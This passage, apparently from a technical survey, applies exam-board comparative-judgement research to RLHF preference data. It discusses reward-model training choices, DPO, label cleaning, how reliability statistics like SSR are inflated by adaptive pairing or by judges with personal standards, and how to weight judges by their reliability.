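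The same distortion affects score gaps. Suppose the pool of judges would split 60 to 40 on each of thousands of similar pairs, and ten judges vote on each pair. The majority, with a coin toss for ties, will favour the generally preferred answer in about 73 per cent of pairs, so a network trained on majority labels learns a gap of about 1.01. With three judges per pair, it learns a gap of 0.61. If it is trained on every vote instead, it learns a gap of 0.405 regardless of the number of judges. A developer who hires more experts but keeps using majority labels therefore unintentionally widens the score gaps.

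*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) works out the general theory for yes-or-no labels. With majority labels, the exaggeration grows roughly as the square root of the number of judges. Keeping all the votes gives the right scale, and the estimate improves faster as judges are added. This advantage depends on the right model of how judges choose. If the model is wrong, for example because some judges are much more consistent than others, adding votes per item soon stops helping the all-votes method, while the majority method keeps improving at its slower rate. One response, used in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), is to estimate each judge's reliability along with the scores. Cheng and colleagues' theory also assumes that all the judges apply the same underlying criterion, which a panel of experts may not do.

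In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Bradley-Terry reward models on two real preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either majority labels or every vote. On MultiPref pairs where the judges agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on every vote. But both models were about as confident on pairs that divided the judges, so training on every vote made the predictions less confident overall without teaching the model which pairs were contested.

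Even a correct proportion does not show why the votes split. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks one answer in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. They would not accept this if the annotator's choices varied with the wording of the question or the order of the answers, but a 75 per cent label is the same in both cases.

### When the order is enough

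Some uses of a reward model need only the order of the scores. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score, so any scores with the right order give the same result. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that Bradley-Terry is a sound choice but not a necessary one. Their alternative trains an ordinary classifier on individual answers rather than pairs, with each answer labelled as a winner or a loser, and uses the predicted log-odds of winning as the score.

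They compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 set-ups, using simulated judges who chose wrongly between 5 and 38 per cent of the time. Each reward model had to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as errors increased, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. Two judges who each err independently on 10 per cent of pairs will agree on 82 per cent of them. Agreement in crowdsourced data has often been much lower. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite agreement of about 63 per cent between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and about 73 per cent among OpenAI's labellers. Agreement above 82 per cent on an expert panel would be a reason to stay with Bradley-Terry.

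The order is not enough for reinforcement learning. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the model it started as. With that penalty, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. Take three answers that the reference model finds equally likely, with β = 1. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give the top answer a probability of 67 per cent, while scores of 0, 1 and 4 give it 94 per cent. Best-of-N sampling would pick the same answer either way. It also follows that stretching every gap 2.5 times, as ten-judge majority labels did in the example above, has the same effect as cutting the penalty to 40 per cent of its intended strength.

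The logistic curve is an assumption about how score gaps turn into probabilities, and the choice of curve matters if the sizes of the gaps matter. Kallus (2025) shows in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that a wrong curve can bias the inferred scores and hence the policy. His methods learn the policy without fixing the curve in advance, though they still assume that choices depend on a difference between two scores. The data can determine the spacing of the scores only if they are varied enough, which in practice means comparing at least three answers to a prompt with one another. With only two answers, a large gap with a flat curve fits as well as a small gap with a steep one. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary rankings, estimating both the curve and each competitor's strength from the data.

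### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the best policy also works in reverse. Given a policy, one can calculate the scores for which it would be the best one:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is very hard to compute, but it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, which uses only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used this to remove the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), keeps the loss −log σ(gap) but calculates the gap from how much the policy has raised or lowered the probability of each answer relative to the reference model. If β is 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the gap is 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2) = 0.139 and the loss is 0.626, down from 0.693 at the start. Each training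 step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the policy's implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order.

In the original tests, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the usual reinforcement learning method at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding short dialogues. DPO is also much simpler to run, because the policy does not have to generate new answers during training.

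DPO makes the same statistical assumptions as fitting a reward model, but it leaves the developer without a separate scoring model to test on new answers before training the policy. The choice of label matters just as much. If experts split 6 to 4 and the developer uses the majority label, DPO pushes the policy itself towards the majority's answer without limit. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier warning by Azar and colleagues that DPO can overfit badly when all the sampled preferences for a pair favour the same answer, which is always the case when a pair has a single label.

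### Searching for doubtful labels

Because the network learns from all the pairs at once, its scores can contradict some of the labels it was trained on. Wang and colleagues used this in 2024 to look for labeling mistakes. They trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic dataset, each time in a different random order, and averaged the ten score gaps for every pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, which means that the models, on average, gave a higher score to the answer the human judge had rejected.

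As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the human label on 95.6 per cent of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, on 54.4 per cent of those with gaps near zero, and on only 16.4 per cent of the 500 with the most negative gaps. A reward model trained only on the most negative fifth of the training data did worse than guessing, and flipping those labels improved it. The researchers also softened some labels, for example by replacing 1 with 0.9, which limits the gap that minimises the loss for a pair to ln 9, or about 2.2. Reinforcement learning with the resulting reward models was more stable, and GPT-4 rated the final policies as clearly less harmful but only slightly more helpful.

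Later work has favoured removing doubtful pairs over flipping them. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets, using DPO to train the policy and a separate reward model to score the results. On the Anthropic data, training without cleaning gave an average score of 6.00. Removing the pairs flagged by an ensemble like Wang and colleagues' raised this to 6.33, while flipping them lowered it to 5.25. Removing pairs when a majority of six public reward models disagreed with the label gave the highest average score on all four datasets, including 7.29 on Anthropic's. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, for which ranking the answers meant little.

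Neither study had labels known to be correct. Both used other AI models to judge the cleaning, and those models may favour the same kinds of answers as the models that flagged the pairs. Ten networks trained on the same data will also share any bias found in most of its labels. If most judges favour long answers, the ensemble will flag a pair in which an expert chose the short answer because the long one was wrong. Removing such pairs automatically could therefore discard the knowledge that the developer hired experts to supply. It is safer to send flagged pairs to a second expert, who can tell a mistake from a well-reasoned minority view.

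## How reliability is measured, and how it can be overstated

A second expert can check a doubtful pair, but an exam board also needs to know how far it can trust the whole scale. The most direct test is to have a second panel of similar judges compare the same scripts and see whether they produce the same scale. That doubles the cost, so most researchers estimate reliability from the first panel's choices, most often with a statistic called scale separation reliability (SSR).

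### What SSR measures

The fitted model gives every script a scale value and a standard error, which shows how uncertain that value is. Scale values vary partly because the scripts differ in quality and partly because every value contains some error. SSR is the estimated share of the variance that is not error:

SSR = (observed variance − mean squared standard error) / observed variance

If the scale values have a variance of 2.0 and their squared standard errors average 0.4, SSR is (2.0 − 0.4) / 2.0 = 0.8. Researchers usually call 0.7 acceptable and 0.8 high. But the typical standard error is 0.63 logits, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for one script extends about 1.2 logits on either side of its estimate. The standard deviation of all the scale values is only 1.4 logits, so many scripts could swap ranks with their neighbours.

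SSR also predicts how closely two panels would agree. A second panel's scale would contain the same real differences between scripts but different errors. The two scales would share only the 1.6 of variance that comes from real differences, so their correlation should be about 1.6 / 2.0, or 0.8 again. "Real" means only that similar judges would reproduce the difference. If every judge likes neat handwriting, that preference adds to the 1.6 and raises SSR.

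SSR depends on the scripts as well as the judges. Suppose the same panel, working just as precisely, compares only scripts from one strong class, and the real variance is 0.4 instead of 1.6. The error variance is still 0.4, so SSR drops to 0.5. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) makes the general point that more varied work gives more reliable results. An AI model's answers to one prompt are often as alike as essays from a single class, so experts who compare them carefully may still get a low SSR.

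Exam researchers borrowed SSR from the Rasch model for ordinary tests, and it was not obvious that it would mean the same thing for comparisons. Verhavert and colleagues tested this on 27 datasets from their 15 assessments, where SSR averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.93. They split each panel into two halves, fitted a separate scale to each half's choices, and correlated the two scales. They tried every possible split (126 for a panel of ten), up to a limit of 1,000 for large panels.

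The correlation between the halves was close enough to the SSR of a single half for the researchers to conclude that SSR does reflect agreement between panels. However, allowing for sampling error, the two figures could differ by as much as 0.3 in either direction in any one dataset. The halves were also not fully independent, because the software avoided sending out pairs that other judges had already seen. Five of the assessments had been repeated with separate panels, with similar results.

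### Judges with different standards

Scale separation reliability (SSR) can be too high if judges have personal standards and each judge makes many comparisons. For example, if a teacher dislikes flowery prose, the model treats the teacher's repeated choices against it as independent evidence, so the standard errors are too small.

SSR can overstate how closely a new panel's results would match the original panel's. Suppose each script appears in 20 comparisons, five from each of four judges. Suppose also that the real variance between scripts is 1.675, and that judges' personal departures from the general view of a script have a variance of 0.5. Averaging over four judges reduces that 0.5 to 0.125. Chance in the individual choices adds another 0.2, so the observed variance is 2.0. The standard errors reflect only the 0.2, so SSR is 1.8/2.0, or 0.90. A new panel of four would share only the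 1.675 with the original panel, so the correlation between them would be 1.675/2.0, or 0.84. If both panels made twice as many comparisons, SSR would rise to 0.95 but the correlation only to 0.88.

Adding judges would help more than collecting extra comparisons from the same judges. If twenty judges each saw a script once, differences in their personal views would appear as ordinary inconsistency between choices, which the standard errors reflect.

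Splitting the panel by judge reveals the problem, because each judge's habits stay within one half. In the example, the two halves would correlate at 0.72. This understates the reliability of the whole panel, because each half has only half the data. The usual correction, the Spearman-Brown formula, turns a split-half correlation r into 2r / (1 + r), which here gives 0.84, the correct reliability for the whole panel.

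In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) calculated SSR and split-half correlations from the original choices in 101 judging sessions, about three-quarters of them in education. The median SSR was 0.91 and the median split-half correlation was 0.79. The Spearman-Brown formula raises the 0.79 to 0.88, so SSR seems to overstate reliability only slightly in a typical session. (The formula was designed for tests made up of separate questions, so it is only an approximation here.) In some sessions the gap is much larger. One session with nine novice judges had an SSR of 0.76 but a split-half correlation of just 0.26, or 0.41 after correction.

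Kinnear and colleagues recommend aiming for an SSR of at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. For the 64 sessions in which software had not matched scripts by quality, they also calculated SSR from half of each panel. When this half-panel SSR was above 0.8, the two halves correlated at more than 0.7 in 32 of 35 cases.

This problem also complicates comparisons between experts and novices. In the data that Verhavert and colleagues used, nine professors of medicine comparing students' written reflections reached an SSR of 0.77 with 19 comparisons per text. A panel of 35 laypeople reached 0.67 on the same texts, even with 30 comparisons per text. Seven recruitment consultants comparing CVs reached 0.88, while two groups of about fifty psychology students reached 0.62 and 0.66 with somewhat fewer comparisons per CV.

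These results suggest that experts agree with one another more than novices do, but the experts also worked in much smaller panels. Each consultant made about 66 comparisons and each student about six. Personal standards inflate SSR most when a few judges each make many comparisons, so some of the experts' advantage may not be real. A developer who hires five specialists to label thousands of pairs would face the same problem.

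### How many comparisons a script needs

Standard errors shrink slowly as comparisons accumulate. If a script has a probability p of winning a comparison, that comparison adds p(1 − p) of information about the script's value, and the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A comparison between two equal scripts adds the most, 0.25, while one that the script has a 95 per cent chance of winning adds only about 0.05. If the opponents' values are already known, 16 comparisons with equal scripts give a standard error of 0.5 logits, and reducing it to 0.25 takes 64.

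The table shows the highest reliability a panel could reach with scripts whose true variance is 1.6, if each script were compared only with equally good scripts whose values were already known.

| Comparisons per script | Standard error, in logits | SSR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

Real sessions fall well short of this, because many pairs are uneven and the opponents' values are uncertain too. In *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* (Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, 2022), 15 examiners compared 160 economics essays from the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification. Each essay appeared in about 30 comparisons. The average standard error was 0.56, whereas 30 ideal comparisons would have given 0.37.

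Practical advice therefore comes from past sessions. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (2019), also from Verhavert's group, covers 49 assessments. About 14 comparisons per script were enough for an SSR of 0.70, and about 37 for 0.90. Beyond some point, much more judging raises the SSR only slightly.

Crompvoets and colleagues recommend at least 41 comparisons per script, a threshold for trusting SSR itself rather than for achieving reliability. In simulations, they compared SSR with the true reliability, calculated as the squared correlation between true and estimated values. In the hardest case, with 20 scripts and a real variance of only 0.5, it took 41 comparisons per script for the lower end of SSR's 95 per cent range to come within 0.10 of the true reliability. A margin of 0.05 took 72 comparisons, and a margin of 0.03 took 112. A session with 15 comparisons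 per script may well be reliable, but its SSR is weak evidence of that.

Kinnear and colleagues are more lenient and consider ten comparisons "for every representation" generally sufficient. This could mean that each script appears in ten pairs. But when they discuss planning a study, they divide the total number of comparisons by the number of scripts. By that count, each script would appear in twenty pairs, since every comparison involves two scripts. Anyone budgeting expert time needs to know which count a guideline uses, because the second requires twice as many comparisons.

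### Adaptive pairing

If comparisons between scripts of similar quality are the most informative, pairing scripts at random seems wasteful. Adaptive pairing uses the results so far to match scripts that appear close in quality. The idea comes from computerised tests that choose each question based on the student's earlier answers, which can halve the number of questions needed.

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the system that a team at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed with Pollitt. In a 2009 trial, 28 judges assessed 357 design and technology portfolios. The software paired portfolios at random in the first round, then for three rounds matched those with equal numbers of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, it estimated each portfolio's scale value and chose pairs about 0.67 logits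 apart. The better portfolio in such a pair should win two times out of three, and the comparison gives about 90 per cent of the information that an evenly matched pair would. The judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6 per cent of all possible pairs, and the scale separation reliability (SSR) was 0.95.

The weakness of adaptive pairing is that it uses early results, which are partly luck, to decide which scripts to compare next. In the extreme case where all the scripts are equally good, judges in effect toss a coin, and after four rounds about one script in sixteen will have won every time. If pairing is random, that script's next opponents are average. If it wins ten of its next twenty comparisons, it has 14 wins out of 24, which puts it only 0.34 logits above average. With adaptive pairing, it meets other scripts that were just as lucky. It still wins about half the time, but against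 opponents with high estimated values, so its own estimate stays high. Unlucky scripts likewise meet each other and their estimates stay low, so the scale stretches at both ends.

This stretching inflates the observed variance. The standard errors stay small because evenly matched pairs appear to carry the most information. Both effects raise SSR towards 1.

An analyst cannot easily detect the problem in the finished data. Hamilton and Tawn show that a given set of pairs and choices leads to the same maximum-likelihood estimates whether the pairing was random or adaptive, but adaptive pairing makes misleading sets of results more likely.

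Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated the process and found that SSR could exceed 0.8 when the data were random, even though a scale made from random choices has a true reliability of zero. Wheadon worked for No More Marking, which later stopped investigating an adaptive system of its own.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, then tested real examiners, using the 150 GCSE English essays that Hamilton and Tawn later reanalysed. Eighteen examiners judged the essays in adaptively chosen pairs, with about 14 comparisons per essay. They also compared nearly every possible pair within a subset of 20 essays, as a check on how much the adaptive scale had stretched. Sixteen other examiners judged all the essays in random pairs.

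The SSR was 0.97 in the adaptive session, 0.82 from comparisons of every pair in the subset, and 0.70 in the session with random pairs. Most of the inflation comes from the wider spread of the adaptive scale, which had a standard deviation of 4.65 logits, compared with 1.77 in the random session. An SSR of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 4.65 implies a mean squared error of about 0.65. The same error with a standard deviation of 1.77 would give an SSR of only about 0.8.

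Outside evidence does not support the idea that adaptive pairing produced a better scale, even though its reliability was still higher after correction (0.82 against 0.70 for random pairs). Vitello and Bramley correlated both scales with the principal examiner's marks, for the same essays and for a different essay by each student. The scale from random pairs correlated slightly more strongly with those marks.

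Kinnear and colleagues also found higher scale separation reliability (SSR) in adaptive sessions. Among sessions with fewer than 52 comparisons per script, SSR averaged 0.92 across 19 adaptive sessions and 0.85 across 32 non-adaptive ones. Some of that gap could be a real gain in precision, since SSR alone cannot distinguish a real gain from an inflated estimate.

Stretching changes distances more than order, so it does the most harm where distances matter, as in marks and training targets.

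### Replies and remedies

Pollitt objected in 2015 that the critics' simulations did not represent real assessments. The disagreement depends largely on how much scripts really differ in quality. If the differences are huge, most random pairs are one-sided and provide little information, so adaptive pairing can help a lot. Luck also matters less, because the better script nearly always wins. Earlier adaptive sessions could not settle the question, because adaptive pairing may have inflated the differences they reported. The GCSE study, which responded to Pollitt's objection, used real examiners, and its results from random pairs suggested that the differences were modest.

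Kimbell, who led the Goldsmiths project, accepts that the original software could inflate SSR. He also reports a worrying result from the system's own developer. Two panels each judged the same International Baccalaureate essays, and SSR was 0.95, but the two scales correlated at only 0.64. Two earlier studies of mathematics assessments found closer agreement between panels, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 and an SSR of around 0.9. A high SSR from an adaptive session can therefore be roughly right or far too high, and these studies needed a second panel to distinguish the two cases.

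The developer responded by making the pairing less adaptive, based on simulations by Rangel-Smith and Lynch. The software now keeps a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 logits between the two scripts, and users should not trust SSR until there have been enough rounds (at least 15 for a gap of 1.5). When Kimbell asked about these proposals in 2020, Bramley thought a gap of 1.5 sensible and agreed that 15 rounds would remove the bias, assuming a realistic standard deviation of 1.9 logits. The simulations also included a value of 6.6 for expert judges. With a spread that large, a script one standard deviation above another would win more than 99.8 per cent of the time, which is hard to believe for essays.

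Bramley also asked whether adaptivity was still worthwhile. The information formula suggests that much of its benefit has gone. A pair 0.67 logits apart carries 0.224 units of information, and a pair 1.5 logits apart carries 0.149. If scripts have a standard deviation of 1.9, a random pair carries about 0.125 on average. A pair 2.5 logits apart carries only 0.070, less than the random average. Kimbell replies that adaptivity is a matter of degree and that a moderate amount can still save judging time. It may help most at the ends of the scale, where random opponents are usually a poor match.

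Another remedy is to keep the adaptive pairing and correct the estimates afterwards. On the adaptive GCSE data, Hamilton and Tawn found that most penalties left the estimates much too spread out. Firth's method, which they preferred for random pairs, gave a standard deviation of 4.02, while the full set of judgments indicated a value between 1.24 and 1.45. The alpha adjustment came closest, with 1.91 at its ordinary setting and 1.43 at a stronger one.

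To correct the bias, Hamilton and Tawn prefer to treat the estimated values as true and simulate the whole session many times with the same pairing rule. If the simulated sessions raise a script's value by an average of 0.8 logits, the researcher subtracts 0.8 from the original estimate. In tests with Swiss pairing, 40 simulated sessions were enough to remove nearly all the bias. But the method requires the exact pairing rule, which Hamilton and Tawn could not obtain for the GCSE session.

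Reference sets deal with the cause of the stretching. Computerised tests avoid the problem because researchers fix the difficulty of each question in advance, in a separate study with hundreds of students. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer did something similar with 160 economics essays. They took 20 out of the scale and fixed the values of the other 140. Examiners then compared each of the 20 ten times with fixed essays of similar estimated quality. An essay that won an early comparison by luck could still be paired with a stronger one, but that luck no longer affected the stronger essay's value.

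With a reference set whose SSR was 0.91, the standard deviation of the 20 essays' scores stayed within about 0.12 of the original 2.15. With a poor reference set, which had only eight comparisons per essay and an SSR of 0.50, the standard deviation was about 1 logit too high. A reference set therefore prevents stretching only if it is accurate. The test conditions were also favorable, because the examiners had already judged the same essays when they built the scale.

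Companies that sell adaptive systems now acknowledge that the inflation was real. One of them, RM Compare, advises customers in *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* to aim for an SSR of 0.8 in high-stakes work. It suggests starting with about ten comparisons per item, watching SSR as the session runs, and adding rounds only if the target has not been reached. But the guideline of ten comes from Kinnear and colleagues, whose analysis of the number of comparisons used non-adaptive sessions. Stopping as soon as SSR passes a target adds a further bias, because SSR fluctuates and some sessions will stop when it is high by chance. It would be safer to fix the number of comparisons in advance, or to check the final scale with a second panel.

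### Reliability in preference data

Exam researchers have studied scripts rather than reward models, so applying their findings to preference data involves some inference. Developers tend to describe a dataset by how often its judges agree, as with the 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. The agreement rate depends heavily on which pairs the judges see. Two judges who each have a 95 per cent chance of picking the better answer will agree on about 90 per cent of pairs, but if the chance is 60 per cent, they will agree on 52 per cent. A developer can therefore raise the agreement rate by collecting easier pairs.

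A split-half test would be a closer equivalent than SSR, which requires standard errors that can't be usefully estimated for answers appearing in a single comparison. The developer would divide the judges at random, train one reward model on each half's choices, and correlate the two models' score gaps between the answers in new pairs. Score gaps are better than raw scores because each prompt's scores can shift by an arbitrary constant.

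This test could also overstate reliability. If both reward models start from the same language model, they may share preferences that neither group of judges taught them. Researchers could check for this by repeating the procedure with labels decided by coin toss, an idea suggested by Bramley and Wheadon's use of random data. If the two reward models still agree noticeably, that agreement comes from the training method, not the judges.

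AI developers may do something roughly similar to adaptive pairing by using the current reward model to choose which answers judges compare next. Suppose the first batch of labels happens to favour bullet points. If the developer then collects comparisons only among the highest-scoring answers, nearly all of those answers will have bullet points, and the new labels will contain little evidence to correct the mistake. Including some randomly chosen pairs in every batch would reduce this risk.

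Filtering pairs can make a reward model look more accurate without improving it. Suppose half the pairs in a test set are easy (each judge picks the better answer 95 per cent of the time) and half are hard (60 per cent). Three judges label each pair by majority vote. A reward model that always picks the better answer will match 82 per cent of the labels. If the developer then keeps only the pairs on which all three judges agreed, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends for training data, most of the hard pairs disappear and the same reward model matches 94 per cent of the remaining labels.

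The distortion is greater if the filter uses a model's own scores. The average scores of the ten reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on Anthropic's data contradicted about a quarter of the labels. If a developer removed those pairs from a test set as probable mistakes, the ensemble's accuracy would rise from about 75 per cent to 100 per cent by construction. A new reward model that scored pairs similarly would also appear too accurate, even if many of the removed labels were correct. Removing doubtful pairs may still improve training, as Yeh and Li's results suggest, but accuracy on the remaining pairs cannot show whether it did.

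The simplest protection is to set aside a random sample of pairs before any filtering and have several judges label each one. The extra labels show the highest accuracy a reward model could reach. In the example with easy and hard pairs, even a perfect reward model would match a single judge's choice only 77.5 per cent of the time, so a reported accuracy of 94 per cent against single labels on an unfiltered sample would be a reason to look for an error.

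## Why expert judges disagree, and what pooling does with the disagreement

In the example of easy and hard pairs, judges disagreed only because some pairs were hard to judge. Experts also disagree because they are careless, value different things, or have no real view on the question. The data look the same in every case, a vote for one item or the other, but collecting more votes does not resolve every kind of disagreement.

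### Four sources of disagreement

Experts sometimes disagree because one of them makes a mistake or because the two items are close in quality. Thurstone's model uses the frequency of these occasional reversals to infer how far apart the items are. The reversals go in both directions, so collecting more judgments averages them out.

A careless judge guesses, or always clicks on the left-hand script. If each script appears on the left half the time, both habits amount to tossing a coin. Collecting more judgments then recovers the right order of the scripts but not the right spacing between them. If a fifth of all choices are coin tosses, a true gap of 1 logit will look like 0.78 and a true gap of 4 will look like 2.05, however many choices the judges make. The distorted spacing matters most when a developer trains a policy on the scores.

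Judges can also have different ideas of quality. One examiner rewards a bold argument and another rewards accurate detail, and both would make the same choices again next week. Pooling their judgments produces a compromise that depends on how many examiners of each kind the board happened to hire. Collecting more judgments from the same mix of examiners only makes the estimate of that compromise more precise.

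Finally, a judge may have no settled view, for example when asked which of two polite greetings is better. Some judges will then choose at random, which has the same effect as carelessness. Others will go by whatever catches their attention, such as the wording of the question. If every judge sees the same wording, its effect is a shared error, which pooling does not cancel.

Showing judges some pairs twice helps to separate these cases.

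| Source | When the same judge sees the pair again | Do more judgments help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and close calls | Reverses some close pairs | Yes | Nothing else needed |
| Carelessness | Reverses even obvious pairs | With the order, not the spacing | Screening judges, or weighting them |
| Different ideas of quality | Makes the same choice | No | Clearer instructions, or separate scales |
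| No settled view | Often reverses, especially if the wording or order changes | Not if all judges see the same cues | Varying the wording, or dropping the question |

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in most widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice, so this check cannot be run on them.

### Judges who do not fit

Exam researchers look for unusual judges with a misfit statistic, which compares each judge's choices with the fitted scale. For each comparison, let p be the model's probability that the judge picks the left-hand script, and let x be 1 if the judge did pick it and 0 if not. Then

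misfit = Σ(x − p)² / Σp(1 − p)

where both sums run over all of the judge's comparisons. The denominator is the amount of inconsistency the model predicts, so a judge who behaves as predicted scores about 1. A judge who keeps preferring scripts far down the scale scores higher.

The statistic only works when the pairs are uneven. A judge who tossed a coin over pairs 2 logits apart would score about 3.8 on average, but only about 1.23 over pairs 0.67 logits apart, the gap that the Goldsmiths software aimed for. With perfectly matched pairs, every judge scores exactly 1, because neither choice is more surprising than the other. Adaptive pairing makes careless judges harder to find because it matches items more evenly.

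Whitehouse and Pollitt used the statistic in an adaptive session in which 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays about managing river floods. They suggest treating any judge who scores above 1.2 or 1.3 as suspect, but the average in their session was only 0.78, so they set their thresholds relative to the panel. One judge scored more than two standard deviations above the average (over 1.14), and three more scored at least one standard deviation above it (over 0.96).

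The evidence against those three is weak. A score of 0.96 is slightly better than the model predicts. In any panel whose scores follow a bell curve, about one judge in six will be more than one standard deviation above the average. For 23 judges, that is about four, the number Whitehouse and Pollitt found.

In a real exam, the board could handle a misfitting judge in three ways. It could give the judge feedback and let them continue, give feedback and remove them from the session, or delete their choices and have other judges repeat the work. All three bring the results closer to the panel's view, whether or not the panel was right. In this session, the pooled scale correlated at only 0.63 with the essays' original marks, so a judge who valued exactly what the markers valued might have looked like a misfit.

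Scripts can misfit too, and 20 of the 564 essays drew unusually inconsistent choices. Whitehouse and Pollitt suggest sending such essays to senior judges. An essay that divides a panel may be unconventional rather than badly judged, so it deserves a closer reading.

### Who counts as an expert

The essays came from an AS-level exam, which students usually take a year after their GCSEs. Judges who taught only GCSE classes had an average misfit of 1.19, compared with 0.67 for those who taught only at the higher level and 0.82 for those who taught both. The difference was statistically significant, and Whitehouse and Pollitt conclude that judges should teach at the level they are judging. But only two of the 23 judges had no current or recent teaching experience at the higher level, so the result is weak evidence for a rule about whom to hire.

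Examining experience made no detectable difference, and neither did giving judges a full day of training instead of a 40-minute telephone briefing, but the study had so few judges that it could easily have missed an effect. Whitehouse and Pollitt also cite earlier research in which trainee teachers, after a day's training from the principal examiner, marked parts of a GCSE English paper almost as reliably as experienced examiners. Knowledge of the subject and a shared idea of the standard may matter more than years of experience.

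Slower judges tended to misfit more. The correlation between a judge's typical decision time and misfit was 0.60, and it rose to 0.79 without one experienced examiner who had used the session to critique the assessment objectives. Whitehouse and Pollitt suggest that a consistently slow judge may be looking for qualities that the essays do not display. A developer who screened out only the fastest judges as careless would miss this kind of disagreement.

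The choice of experts partly determines what the reward model learns. Hospital consultants and family doctors may both be well qualified to compare answers to a patient's question, yet consultants might prefer a complete list of possible diagnoses while family doctors prefer clear advice on what to do next. Misfit is not a sound basis for choosing which group to hire, because whichever group is in the minority would probably misfit. In a panel of twenty consultants and three family doctors, that would be the family doctors.

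### A weight for each judge

Instead of removing judges, a researcher can estimate how much to trust each one. The usual method adds a parameter β for each judge k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = σ(β_k(a − b))

A judge with a β of 1 follows the ordinary model, one with a β of 0 is guessing, and one with a negative β tends to pick the worse item. The software estimates the judges' weights and the items' scores together, so judges whose choices match the estimated scores gain influence over them. On a close pair, a choice by a judge with a β of 0.5 carries a quarter as much information as one by a judge with a β of 1.

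The heterogeneous Thurstone model does the same with the normal curve. The older Crowd-BT method (2013) instead gives each judge a fixed chance of reversing the choice the ordinary model would produce. The difference matters on easy pairs. With a gap of 4 logits, a judge with a β of 0.5 picks the better item 88 per cent of the time, while a Crowd-BT judge who reverses a quarter of choices picks it 74 per cent. Crowd-BT therefore suits careless judges, while the β formula suits judges of limited skill who still get obvious cases right.

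Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove that estimating each judge's precision gives more accurate scores in large samples than treating all judges alike. They assume in the proof that judges differ only in precision, and state that they treat disagreement as a difference in expertise, not in what people value.

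In practice, the benefit depends on how bad the worst judges are. Shejole and colleagues compared several methods on crowdworkers' judgments of which of two faces was older and which of two passages was harder to read. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, ranked 28 image compression systems using a model in which each judge guesses on some fraction of pairs. (Aczel and Theis worked for a company that sells this kind of evaluation.)

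| Data | Measure | Equal weights | Best result with judge weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (Shejole and colleagues) | Pairs in the right order | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Reading passages (Shejole and colleagues) | Pairs in the right order | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| Reading passages (Xie and colleagues) | Rank correlation with known levels | 0.340 | 0.375 |
| Images, screened judges (Aczel and colleagues) | Resampled panels that find the best system | 98.9% | 99.9% |
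| Images, all judges (Aczel and colleagues) | Resampled panels that find the best system | 75.3% | 99.3% |

The gain on faces was tiny partly because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age differences. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers until spammers made up 44 per cent of the workforce, the equal-weight model got much worse, while the best judge-weight models still performed well. In the image results, weights likewise helped a great deal when the panel included people who had not passed checks on their eyesight and screens, but hardly at all when everyone had passed. In another image dataset, with five careful judges, equal weights gave a slightly better overall ranking. A developer who has already selected good experts can therefore expect little from judge-weight models. These models also need many choices from each judge,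 or the weights will mostly reflect luck.

A larger concern is that the weights can penalize judges who disagree for good reason. Aczel and colleagues found that a judge's estimated quality correlated with agreement with the final ranking, at 0.55 among screened judges and 0.72 among unscreened ones. Giving dissenting judges less weight helps if they are inattentive, but a specialist who consistently notices a fault that most colleagues overlook will also disagree with the final ranking and get a low weight.

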